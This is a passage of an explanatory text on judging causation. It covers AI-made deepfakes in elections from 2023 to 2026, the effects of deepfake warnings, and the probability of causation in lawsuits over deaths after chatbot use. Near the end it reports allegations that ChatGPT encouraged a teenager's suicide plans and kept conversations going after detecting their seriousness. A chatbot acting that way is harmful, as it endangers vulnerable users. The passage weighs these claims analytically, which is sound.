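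Errors in the three quantities multiply. If each could be half or double the starting estimate, the change in the margin could be anywhere from 0.025 to 1.6 points. All three are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction, so analysts can do better by giving each a range of likely values. Suppose that half the effect lasts, and that reach and the switching rate each have about a two-in-three chance of lying within a factor of two of the starting estimate. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the recording was decisive is about one in eight. Reporting that the recording was probably not decisive, with perhaps a one-in-eight chance that it was, is more useful than claiming that AI decided the election or that the recording made no difference.

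The calculation also assumes that the recording moves voters in only one direction. Analysts would have to subtract any who switched to Dunmore in disgust at the forgery.

### Two estimates for 2016

Researchers have applied this reasoning to the false news stories and Russian social media accounts of the 2016 campaign.

The economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow collected 156 false news stories for *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election* (2017) and surveyed about 1,200 Americans after the election, asking whether they remembered seeing particular headlines. Some of the headlines were placebos that the researchers had made up, so nobody could have seen them. People claimed to remember the placebos about as often as the false stories that had really circulated. Without the placebos, the survey would have greatly exaggerated the reach of false news.

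After correcting for this, Allcott and Gentzkow estimated that the average adult had seen and remembered about one false story, most likely one that favoured Trump. To estimate persuasion, they used an existing finding that one extra television advert changes vote shares by about 0.02 percentage points. In an early version of the paper, the average adult remembered 0.92 stories favouring Trump and 0.23 favouring Clinton, a gap of about 0.7. If a story persuades as well as an advert, the effect on vote share is 0.7 × 0.02, or 0.014 points. The effect on the margin is about twice that, whereas Trump's smallest margin in the three decisive states was 0.2 points. They concluded in the same version that a single false story would need to be as persuasive as 36 television adverts to have changed the result.

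The borrowed number is the weak point, since nobody knows whether reading that a candidate has committed a crime affects people as much as one advert or as much as 20. The estimate also depends on which stories are in the database and on what people remembered seeing. But it shows that a critic would have to defend a large effect, equal to 36 adverts per story.

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) had better data on reach. The agency, a Russian company, ran social media accounts that posed as ordinary Americans. The researchers surveyed nearly 1,500 American Twitter users repeatedly during the election campaign and linked their answers to the posts that could have appeared in their feeds. One percent of the users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure to the Russian accounts, and the most exposed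 were strong Republicans, few of whom were likely to vote for Clinton. Posts from news organisations and American politicians far outnumbered the Russian ones. The study found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

Total exposure was large, but the share of voters reached who could be persuaded was small. The finding covers one platform and leaves out the hacked emails, which reached people through the news. Exposure also wasn't random, and 1,500 people are too few to detect a shift of a few tenths of a point. The study therefore provides strong evidence against a large effect on the platform's users but little evidence about a tiny one.

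### Effects the calculation leaves out

Critics of this arithmetic argue that messages also work indirectly, so multiplying direct reach by direct persuasion underestimates their total effect. The main indirect routes are news coverage, turnout, donations and trust, and researchers can measure each to some extent.

Reports about the Dunmore recording would reach people who never heard it, and some of them would believe it was real. Analysts can count these people by asking a random sample of voters which stories they came across and where, including a few invented stories to correct for false memories. They should use a separate switching rate for this group, because many reports will have included Dunmore's denial. Coverage of the recording also takes time away from other topics. If Dunmore planned to spend the last weekend talking about schools and talked about the recording instead, researchers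 could compare how much of the news was about her policies with the same weekend in similar races. Experiments or natural comparisons between whole towns, such as the Fox News study, capture more of these indirect effects because they include what neighbours tell each other.

Turnout is easier to check because officials record who voted. A field experiment in Mexico, summarised in EGAP's *Brief 17*, randomly assigned polling precincts to receive information about local corruption. Turnout fell by 1.3 points and votes for the incumbent party fell by 0.43 points, which means much of the effect was people staying at home. de Figueiredo, Hidalgo and Kasahara distributed 187,177 leaflets before the second round of a mayoral election in São Paulo. Leaflets about the challenger's record reduced turnout by 1.9 points and raised the opponent's vote by 2.6 points. Both results are larger than Incerti's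 average of zero.

A supporter who stays at home reduces Dunmore's margin by one vote, half as much as one who switches to her opponent. Suppose that the recording kept at home 4 percent of the 100,000 people it could have moved, in addition to causing the 1,000 lasting switches. Her margin would have fallen by 4,000 votes through abstention and 2,000 through switching, and the total of 6,000 equals the margin by which she lost. Investigators could test for this by comparing turnout among her registered supporters in places where the recording spread widely and places where it didn't, after allowing for turnout in earlier elections.

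Donations leave dated records, so a sudden drop is easier to detect than a change in opinion. AI can influence giving, as Hackenburg and colleagues found in a separate experiment where chatbots were more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising money for the charity Save the Children. But lost donations affect votes only through what the campaign would have bought with them, and the campaign had almost no time to spend anything in the last two days. A fake released six months earlier could do more damage by persuading donors that the candidate had no chance of winning.

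Trust is the hardest to include, because the damage may fall on later elections and on people who were never fooled. Voters who have heard about many fakes may stop believing genuine recordings, which would help politicians who deny something they really said. Researchers can test this by telling a random half of participants about recent fakes and then asking everyone to judge a mixture of real and forged clips. They could also survey the same people over several years to measure whether trust is falling outside the laboratory, but they couldn't tell how much of the fall came from Dunmore's recording, since by then voters would have heard about many others.

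## AI-made content in real elections, 2023 to 2026

Commentators have said that AI changed the results of several real elections since 2023. Their usual evidence is that a fake appeared and its target then lost, as in Dunmore's case. Researchers can say more when they know roughly how many people a fake reached and how large the winning margin was.

### Slovakia, September 2023

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, a recording spread on social media in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and the journalist Monika Tódová seemed to discuss how to rig the vote, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. Both immediately denied that the conversation had taken place, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs of AI manipulation. The recording came out just as a 48-hour quiet period began, which made it harder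 to rebut. Smer, the party of former prime minister Robert Fico, won 22.9 percent of the vote to Progressive Slovakia's 18.0, and some foreign commentators called the election the first to be swung by deepfakes.

The exit polls, which showed Progressive Slovakia narrowly ahead, are not evidence for this. Exit pollsters interview people who have just voted, so any effect the recording had on those voters had already happened. The gap between the exit polls and the count is therefore a polling error, not a measure of the recording's effect. The relevant polls are those taken before 28 September, which had the two parties roughly level. The recording may have contributed to the five-point gap in the result, but so may ordinary polling error and late movement among Fico's potential supporters. The far-right party Republika had polled above the 5 percent needed to enter parliament for much of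 the year and finished just below it, which is consistent with some of its voters moving to Smer late in the campaign.

In *Beyond the Deepfake Hype* (2024), Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik reply that the focus on one recording hides the conditions that made Slovakia receptive to it, including low trust in institutions, widespread sympathy for Russia, and politicians who spread false stories. This is a good argument against treating the recording as the whole explanation, but a weaker one for thinking it had little effect, since a fake may persuade more people where distrust is already high.

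The size of the margin is better evidence against a decisive effect. Smer finished about 148,000 votes ahead, so roughly 74,000 people, or one voter in 40, would have had to switch from Šimečka's party to Fico's because of the recording. The most optimistic persuasion rate that Kalla and Broockman allow for campaign contact in American general elections is one voter in 175. Even if every Slovak voter had heard the recording, it would have had to persuade them at more than four times that rate.

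Coming first did not by itself decide who governed, however. Fico needed two partners to form a majority, and one of them, the Slovak National Party, won 5.6 percent. With about 19,000 fewer votes, it would have won no seats and the coalition would have had no majority. A fake about Šimečka was more likely to help Smer than this small ally, so the recording probably did not decide whether the ally won seats either. Anyone who calls an effect decisive has to say which result they mean, because in a parliamentary system a few thousand votes can change one result and not another.

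Pollsters could have tested the claim by interviewing a panel of voters before 28 September and again after the election. In the second round they would have asked which recordings people had heard, from a list that included some invented ones. Slovaks abroad offered another comparison, since they voted by post, many of them before the recording appeared. They strongly favoured Progressive Slovakia, so a researcher would have to compare the change in their vote since 2020 with the change at home, and assume that both would have changed by the same amount without the recording.

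### New Hampshire, January 2024

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, automated calls used a clone of President Joe Biden's voice to tell Democrats to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Biden's rival Dean Phillips, had commissioned the calls. The state's attorney general described them as an apparent attempt to suppress voters, and his office estimated that there were between 5,000 and 25,000.

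Biden was not on the ballot, but his supporters wrote in his name, and he beat Phillips by almost 55,000 votes. The calls could only have reduced his lead, so they did not decide the primary.

Whether the calls kept anyone at home is much harder to determine. About 124,000 people voted in the Democratic primary, nearly 60 percent fewer than in 2020, when several leading Democrats were competing for the nomination, and about twice as many as in 2012, when President Obama had no serious opponent. Someone could pick either year to support the conclusion they wanted, but neither comparison is informative, because how competitive the primary was changed turnout by far more than the calls could have.

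Suppose there were 25,000 calls, half of the recipients listened, half of the listeners had planned to vote, and 2 percent of those changed their minds. The calls would then have kept 125 people at home, or about 0.1 percent of the turnout. Field experiments suggest that the number could be even smaller. *Get Out the Vote*, by Donald Green and Alan Gerber, reviews many trials of recorded calls and finds that they barely change turnout, although nearly all of those calls urged people to vote.

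Phone companies log calls, and the state records who voted, so investigators could have looked for an effect by matching the numbers called to registered voters and comparing their turnout with that of similar voters who got no call. In the example above, 12,500 people listened and their turnout fell by one percentage point. Even with a very large comparison group, the smallest detectable effect would be about 1.25 points. Adjusting for whether each person had voted in earlier primaries would lower that threshold, so the study would still be worth doing.

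Kramer later said that he had wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI and that he had gotten $5 million worth of action for about $500. Within three weeks of the calls, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that restrictions on robocalls with artificial voices also covered AI-cloned voices, and it later fined him $6 million. A state jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025. The calls probably affected regulation more than they affected the vote.

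### Romania, November 2024

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had placed in single digits, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with 22.9 percent of the vote. Elena Lasconi came second and qualified for the runoff, beating the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu, by 2,740 votes. On 4 December the president published declassified intelligence reports that described a coordinated campaign for Georgescu on TikTok. According to the reports, some 25,000 accounts had become very active in the two weeks before the vote, and one user had paid $381,000 to people who promoted him. Georgescu had declared no campaign spending. Two days later, the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

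The judges found that breaches of campaign law had distorted the vote and deprived candidates of equal opportunities. They mentioned undeclared funding and the opaque use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence", but did not estimate how many votes these breaches had changed. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, addressed the general issue in an urgent report in January 2025. It advised courts to annul an election only where irregularities might have affected the result, and not to rely on classified intelligence alone. It also recognised that an effect on the result is especially hard to prove for online campaigning.

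The role of AI is also unclear. Most of the published evidence concerned paid influencers and coordinated accounts, which do not require generative AI. The AI system most clearly involved was TikTok's recommender, which chooses the videos each user sees. The European Commission opened a formal investigation of it that December. It also became less clear who had paid for the campaigns. The Romanian news outlet Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced one of the hashtag campaigns that benefited Georgescu to payments by the National Liberal Party, a member of the governing coalition. The party said it had paid for a neutral campaign to encourage voting.

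Georgescu finished about 351,000 votes ahead of Ciolacu, who came third. If the voters won over by the promotion would otherwise have stayed at home or voted for minor candidates, it put Georgescu in the runoff only if it won him at least that many votes, or about one in six of his total. That is equivalent to about one in 25 of the roughly nine million Romanians who used TikTok.

This is far above the rate for American campaign contact, but that rate is a poor guide here because Georgescu was a little-known independent in a crowded first round, and his supporters could watch dozens of his videos over several weeks. A decisive effect is therefore more plausible in Romania than in Slovakia.

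The main rival explanation is that Georgescu appealed to voters who were already discontented. George Simion, the other main far-right candidate, won 13.9 percent in the same round, bringing their combined share to about 37 percent. Romania held the election again in May 2025, after the authorities had barred Georgescu, and Simion won 41 percent in the first round before losing the runoff. Anger at the annulment probably helped him, so the second vote does not show what would have happened in the first without the TikTok campaign. But Simion's result makes it unlikely that fake accounts had created most of Georgescu's support.

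The election could also be compared with two counterfactuals, one without the unlawful promotion and one without TikTok. The answers could be very different, because Georgescu might have become popular on TikTok without any hidden payments. Only the comparison without the unlawful promotion bears on whether anyone cheated.

TikTok has the data for a good test. Platforms often run trials that show randomly chosen users different versions of a recommender. If TikTok was running one in Romania that November, and one version happened to show more of Georgescu's videos, researchers could survey both groups about how they had voted. Without a trial, they could compare votes in areas where the promoted videos had spread more or less widely, after allowing for earlier votes for similar parties. This would be much weaker evidence, because a recommender shows political videos to people who already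 seem to like them.

The annulment is itself a societal outcome, and its cause is much better documented than the cause of Georgescu's success, because the judges gave their reasons in writing, as the Dutch ministers did when they resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The promotion contributed to the annulment of a national election, however many votes it moved.

### The American midterms of 2026

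AI was rare in American campaign advertising in 2024 but common in 2026. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made adverts in the 2024 campaigns. The group's spending figures for the 2026 elections grew quickly.

| Date of count | AI adverts identified | Estimated spending on them |
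|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| 11 October | 220 | More than $137 million |
| After the election | – | $187 million |

The $187 million figure comes from Deck (2026), *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. The project finds these adverts by following news reports, searching for adverts with an AI disclaimer and having its own staff look for signs of AI, as Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains. It calls its totals an undercount, since no federal law requires a disclaimer and about 70 percent of the adverts had none. More thorough searching may explain some of the growth, but it could hardly explain a rise from $50,000 to $187 million.

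Spending is only a rough measure of exposure to fakes. The total includes adverts that used AI to replace stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake, as well as adverts that attributed invented words to an opponent. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) cites an estimate of more than $10 billion for all campaign advertising, so the identified AI adverts made up less than 2 percent of spending.

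Comparing the candidates who used these adverts with those who did not would be misleading. By the October count, Republican campaigns and groups accounted for 81 percent of the adverts and 88 percent of the spending, and the Democrats then swept the elections. Sponsors of AI adverts therefore probably lost more often than other advertisers, even if the adverts worked. A fairer comparison would be between Republicans in similar seats who did and did not use AI adverts, though it could still be skewed because groups spend money where they expect a close race.

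One better design compares neighbouring voters on either side of a television market boundary in the United States, who see different numbers of political adverts. Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti used this design in *Political Advertising and Election Results* (2018) and found that advertising changes vote shares mainly by changing which party's supporters turn out. Researchers could repeat this for AI adverts, though they would need many more AI adverts than one campaign runs. Campaigns could also randomly assign some areas to see an AI advert and others to see an ordinary one with the same script, which would isolate the effect of using AI.

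### The fakes of James Talarico

The best-known fakes of 2026 targeted James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas and a seminary student who often quotes the Bible. In March, the Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* described Republican deepfake adverts, including one of Talarico from the party's Senate campaign committee. Citizens for Sanity, a conservative group, then posted six deepfake adverts in several days. In one, a lifelike Talarico calls Jesus a radical feminist, according to PolitiFact. In another, which the group paid a six-figure sum to promote, he wears a dress and sings a parody of a show tune, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026).

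His opponent, the Texas attorney general Ken Paxton, released another around the start of September. It opens with Talarico at a desk, rewriting the Book of Genesis so that God is "nonbinary" and creates six genders. A notice that AI had generated some of the video appears after 20 seconds. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, explains that the script combined remarks Talarico had really made, took some out of context and altered some of the wording.

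Paxton could therefore have attacked Talarico with genuine clips, so the effect of using AI is the difference between what the fake achieved and what those clips would have achieved. That effect could well be negative. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Walker that Paxton would probably have done better to use the quotations alone than to risk the public's distrust of AI extending to him. Even if the advert gained Paxton nothing, it may still have misled people.

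People made confident claims about such adverts before and after the vote. In the March report, strategists and experts said the adverts "appear to be effective". That month, OECD's *AI Deepfakes Used to Mislead Voters in 2026 US Midterm Campaigns* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, stated that the adverts were eroding voters' trust and that the harm was "realized and ongoing". The entry, which is labelled as AI-written, cites no measurement of trust. In November, after Talarico had won, NPR concluded in a headline that AI adverts "didn't sway voters".

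Wins by candidates like Talarico are weak evidence for that headline. The fakes did not make him lose, but nobody knows what share of the vote he would have won without them. He could have lost two points because of them and still won, or gained two from voters who disliked them.

Comparing his position before and after Paxton's advert wouldn't help either. An Axios article in early August reported a poll that gave Talarico a slim lead, and he went on to win. A naive reading would be that the fake helped him, but several other influences were at work:

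- Paxton's record had put off some Republicans. Fortune (2026) notes that he had faced legal and ethical questions for decades, including an indictment for securities fraud that did not lead to a conviction. Republican leaders in the Senate had backed his opponent in the primary.
- Talarico had an early advantage in advertising. He and his allies spent nearly $30 million between the May runoff and early September, compared with less than $3 million by groups supporting Paxton.
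- Talarico appealed to churchgoing voters and to moderate Republicans, as Radcliffe (2026), in *James Talarico beats Ken Paxton in Texas Democratic breakthrough*, describes.
- The year was good for his party everywhere. ABC News' *Texas Democrat James Talarico speaks out after projected win against Paxton* (2026) refers to a Democratic sweep.

The fakes also competed with many other ads for voters' attention. According to Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026), advertisers spent more than $112 million on the Texas race in the 20 days from 8 September, and almost none of it came from Paxton's own campaign. The six-figure sum spent on the singing Talarico fake was less than 1 percent of that. News coverage and social media sharing gave the fakes some additional free exposure, so spending alone would understate their reach.

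Other targets of fakes have won too. Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) describes a deepfake advert that Andrew Cuomo posted and soon deleted during the 2025 race for mayor of New York, which his opponent Zohran Mamdani won. Days before Ireland's presidential election that October, a fake news bulletin announced that Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. She won with 63 percent of the vote. Such wins are no better evidence of how fakes affect results than losses are, because attackers often target the front-runner, who would usually win anyway.

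### Reviews of many elections

Reviews of many cases should be less vulnerable to one striking result. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections. They report that half of the 78 cases were not intended to deceive. Journalists in Venezuela, for example, had used AI presenters to protect themselves from the government. For each of the deceptive cases, they estimated the cost of making similar content without AI, and found that a video editor or voice actor could have done it for a modest sum. They conclude that misinformation succeeds because people want to believe it, and that making it cheaper to produce changes little.

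This is a careful but-for test of the technology, but it does not measure how many votes the content changed. A voice actor who could have made the fake might have refused, or might have become a witness. Modest savings per item can also add up. Hiring an impersonator for one recording is easy, but a campaign that wants a different fake for each of 200 local contests would notice the savings from using AI.

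Simon and Altay argue that a larger supply of false content matters little because people's attention is limited and most people see little misinformation. Experts who spoke to PolitiFact after the 2024 American election took a similar view. Falsehoods about vote counting and voting machines had circulated widely, but mostly as text and as old or misleading images. Paul Barrett of New York University said that generative AI had turned out not to be necessary to mislead voters. This view is persuasive about 2024 but less secure as a forecast, since campaigns in 2026 spent more than 3,000 times as much on AI adverts as they had two years earlier.

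In a May 2024 briefing, Alan Turing Institute researchers identified AI-enabled interference in 19 of 112 national elections since the start of 2023, but saw no clear sign that the results differed from what they expected based on polls. The polls serve as a counterfactual, and the comparison counts against large effects. But final polls typically miss a party's share by about two points. If analysts averaged the errors across the 19 elections, after noting which side each fake was meant to hurt, the smallest average effect they could reliably detect would be about 1.6 points, and many elections are decided by less than that.

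The reviews also differ on how common AI interference is. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a body of scientists, reported in 2025 that generative AI featured in about 80 percent of the 2024 elections it examined, far more than the Turing Institute's 17 percent. The panel covered a later period and counted any use of AI, harmful or not. Estimates of how often AI does damage in elections can be very low or very high, depending on the definition and how hard the researchers looked.

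These collections, like the incident archives, miss the fakes that nobody noticed, as critics of the reassuring reviews fairly object. The missing fakes weren't necessarily influential, though, since outside private messaging groups most of them probably went unnoticed because few people saw them.

### What the alarm itself does

Warnings about deepfakes reach far more people than most deepfakes do. The effects of these warnings are also easier to study, because researchers can show them to a random group of people without deceiving anyone about a real candidate.

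John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow tested warnings about deepfakes in two survey experiments, reported in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022). The warnings did not make people better at telling manipulated political videos from real ones, but did make them more likely to dismiss the real ones. Emma Hoes and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern with other measures against misinformation, such as fact-checks and media literacy tips, in experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. These reduced belief in false statements but also made people more sceptical of true ones.

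The balance between those two effects depends on how common fakes are. Suppose a voter sees 100 political clips during a campaign and two are fake. If a warning makes the voter 10 percentage points more likely to reject each fake and 5 points more likely to reject each genuine clip, it prevents 0.2 mistakes and causes 4.9. The warning is worth giving only if believing a fake does at least about 25 times as much damage as doubting a genuine clip. If half the clips were fake, the same warning would do more good than harm. Specific warnings avoid most of this trade-off. In 2025, Utah's lieutenant governor told voters to ignore an AI-generated image of election results that was posted before the polls closed, which gave them no reason to doubt the genuine results.

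Fakes can create uncertainty without deceiving people. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick (2020) showed about 2,000 British adults versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. The video was more likely to leave viewers unsure than to mislead them, and those who were unsure reported less trust in news on social media. Similarly, FiftyPlusOne, a site about polling, argues that once a campaign has lost credibility by using AI adverts, voters may also doubt a more credible advert that makes the same claim.

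Politicians can exploit this uncertainty by calling genuine evidence fake, which researchers call the liar's dividend. In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely said that a photograph of a crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was made by AI. Nate Persily of Stanford told Walker that such denials worry him more than voters being fooled. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the tactic in *The Liar's Dividend*, with five experiments on more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who falsely called a scandal misinformation won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen a video of it. The experiments took place before convincing AI video was common, so falsely denying video evidence may work better now.

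The alarm may lower trust in elections themselves, but this is less certain. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch (2024) found that alarming accounts of disinformation made Americans less satisfied with democracy and more willing to support restrictions on speech. They measured these effects soon after people had read one such account, so the effects of years of news coverage may differ.

National surveys cannot easily show whether warnings about AI affect trust in elections, because that trust depends so much on who won. The Pew Research Center found that 88 percent of American voters thought the 2024 election had been run well, compared with 59 percent in 2020, although warnings about AI were far more common in 2024. Among Trump's voters the figure rose from 21 to 93 percent. A swing of that size would hide any plausible effect of the warnings. To isolate that effect, researchers would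 have to follow the same people through several elections and compare those whose side won each time.

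## Explaining a single case

A bereaved family, a defeated candidate or a woman refused a loan wants to know about specific causation, meaning what caused the outcome in their own case. The women in the Lipitor lawsuit had to show this. Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) explain in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a chapter of a manual for US judges, that epidemiology focuses instead on general causation, meaning whether something can cause an outcome at all. Statistics can still put limits on the answer for one person, and records of the event can sometimes narrow those limits.

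### The probability of causation

The probability of causation is the chance that a harm would not have occurred without an exposure, given that both did occur. It turns the but-for test into a number. To estimate it, researchers need two risks: p1, the risk of harm among people who were exposed, and p0, the risk the same people would have run without the exposure. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show that if nothing confounds the comparison, these risks place the probability between two limits:

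lowest value = max(0, 1 − p0/p1)

highest value = min(1, (1 − p0)/p1)

In the invented study of lenders, an AI model refused 12 percent of 100,000 women, and similar lenders without the model refused 10 percent. The risk ratio, p1 divided by p0, is 1.2. For any one woman the model refused, the chance that she would have got the loan without it is at least 1 − 10/12, or 17 percent, and could be as high as 100 percent. If the other lenders had refused 6 percent, the ratio would be 2 and the chance would be at least 50 percent.

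The lowest value assumes that the model refused everyone the other lenders would have refused, plus 2,000 more. But it may also have approved some women whom the others would have refused. If it approved 4,000 such women, then 6,000 of its 12,000 refusals would have happened anyway, and it caused the other half. The refusal rates are 12 and 10 percent in both cases.

The lowest value is therefore the exact answer only if the exposure never prevents the harm. That is a fair assumption for asbestos and lung cancer, but not for a lending model, which will favour some applicants.

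The upper limit falls below 100 percent only when the harm is common. If a hiring program rejects 90 percent of applicants and human recruiters would have rejected 60 percent, the chance that the program cost a rejected applicant an interview is between 33 and 44 percent. Tian and Pearl's formulas cover exposures and harms that are either present or absent. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (2026) extends them to exposures and harms with several levels, such as light, moderate and heavy use of a product, and proves that narrowing the limits requires further assumptions or data.

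### Harms that come sooner

Even when an exposure never protects anyone, the lowest value can mislead because it ignores timing. In *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, Greenland and Robins (1988) imagine soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Over the next 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, whereas 18 would have developed it without the radiation. The six extra cases are 25 percent of the total.

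The radiation may have caused leukaemia in six soldiers and affected no one else. Or it may have brought all 24 cases forward by five years, and so harmed all 24 soldiers. Without it, six of them would have fallen ill after the 20 years were over, and the other 18 within the 20 years but later than they did. Both possibilities produce 24 cases where 18 were expected, so we could tell them apart only by knowing how radiation causes leukaemia, however large the study.

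Whether timing matters depends on the outcome. An election counts votes on one day, so a recording that makes a voter switch on Sunday instead of Monday has no effect on the result of a Tuesday election. Dying a year sooner is a grave harm, but a five-year study would not count it as an extra death if the person would have died within the five years anyway.

### Using more than the totals

Information about the person can raise the lowest possible value of the probability of causation. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derives narrower limits by taking people's characteristics into account. Suppose that 12 of a chatbot's 100,000 users die by suicide in a year and that 10 would have died without the chatbot.

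| | Deaths without the chatbot | Deaths with it | Chance that it caused a given death |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 10 | 12 | At least 17% |
| Adults | 9 | 6 | At least 0% |
| Teenagers | 1 | 6 | At least 83% |

The chatbot must have caused at least five of the teenagers' deaths, so the minimum share of deaths it caused among all users rises from 17 to 42 percent. A lawyer could quote any of these figures for the death of a 16-year-old, but the 83 percent for teenagers is the most relevant because it describes the people most like the victim.

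In the table's example, the chatbot saved at least three adults, which gives its developer a good reason to keep it available to adults. But if the total number of deaths is fixed, each life it saved also means that it caused one more of the deaths that occurred.

Combining an experiment with data on people who made their own choices can narrow the limits further. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented lawsuit over a painkiller. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients given the drug die, compared with 14 of every 1,000 not given it. Based on the trial alone, the chance that the drug caused a given death is at least 12.5 percent. Outside the trial, where patients choose for themselves, 2 of every 1,000 who take the drug die, compared with 28 of every 1,000 who don't.

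The second set of figures decides the case for the family, although it seems to favour the manufacturer. Consider 2,000 patients, half of whom choose the drug. According to the trial, 28 of the 2,000 would die if nobody took it. Among the 1,000 who refused it, 28 died, which accounts for all of those deaths, so none of the 1,000 who took it would have died without it. Two of them died, so the drug must have killed both. Tian and Pearl contrived the numbers to give a clear answer, and real samples have errors.

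### More likely than not

In most civil lawsuits, the person suing has to show that their claim is more likely true than not, meaning a probability above 50 percent. Tortini's *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases* (2014), a law blog post, quotes the American judge Jack Weinstein on how courts differ from regulators. An agency may restrict a toxic substance even if the probability that it causes harm is very low, but a court has to follow the 50 percent rule.

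Many American courts have adopted a risk ratio of 2 as a threshold because it implies a probability of causation of at least 50 percent. The blog's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation* collects examples, including *Cook v. United States*, a 1982 case about a swine flu vaccine. Tian and Pearl call the threshold conservative. If nothing confounds the comparison, a ratio above 2 means the exposure probably caused the harm in a person picked at random from those exposed and harmed, but a ratio below 2 doesn't rule that out. *Epidemiological evidence in proof of specific causation* also argues that proof doesn't require a ratio above 2, except under biological assumptions that nobody has confirmed for any important disease. Greenland and Robins warn that courts using the excess share as the probability of causation will be biased against plaintiffs.

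The threshold also produces abrupt results. At a ratio of 1.9, the exposure caused at least 47 of every 100 harms, but a court that applies the rule mechanically would reject all 100 claims. At 2.1, the minimum rises to 52 and the court would accept them all. In the 1980s the US senator Orrin Hatch proposed paying each victim of radiation a share of full compensation equal to the share of cases attributable to the exposure. That removes the jump, but somebody still has to decide whether a case counts as attributable if the exposure only made it happen sooner.

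### Lawsuits over deaths after chatbot use

Megan Garcia brought the best-known early case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in federal court in Florida in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after months of conversations with a character on the company's app, Character.AI. A judge allowed most of the claims to proceed in May 2025. In January 2026 the company and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused Sewell's death. The settlement is weak evidence either way, because a company may settle to avoid publicity and a family to avoid a painful trial.

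Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025, after the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) lists seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. The design and warning claims call for different counterfactuals. For defective design, the question is whether Adam would have lived if ChatGPT had worked differently, for instance by ending certain conversations. For failure to warn, it is whether a warning would have led him or his parents to act differently. Neither claim requires a comparison with a world without chatbots.

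Many similar cases have followed. An order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought together suits from Los Angeles and San Francisco that February. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated suits on 1 December. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, published the same day, describes families still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

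*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October. A state that accuses a company of misleading consumers about safety can generally win without proving that the product caused any particular death. If OpenAI lost those suits, the loss would therefore be little evidence of whether ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death.

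### What transcripts add

The two sides in the Raine case draw opposite conclusions from the same chats. The family's lawyers allege in Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025) that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's plans and helped him with them. According to Fortune (2025), they also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them. ThePrint reports OpenAI's reply in court that ChatGPT had told Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, and that a "full reading" of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause his death.

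Both accounts of the chats could be accurate. A chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and still give harmful answers at other times. Earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that a person would have died without the chatbot, but they may also make that person more vulnerable to what it says, so they don't settle whether the chatbot caused the death.

Transcripts can establish facts that no population study could:

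- what the chatbot said, and in what order
- whether the person had a plan before the conversation began
- whether a reply discouraged them from talking to their family
- whether they changed their mind after a particular exchange.

Chat logs can't establish what the person would have done if the chatbot had replied differently, and they leave out whatever happened at school or at home. A statistical study can show how often people with similar histories come to harm with and without a chatbot, but not what a chatbot said to one of them. Given the base rate of suicide, a person's chatbot use is by itself weak evidence that the chatbot contributed to their death.

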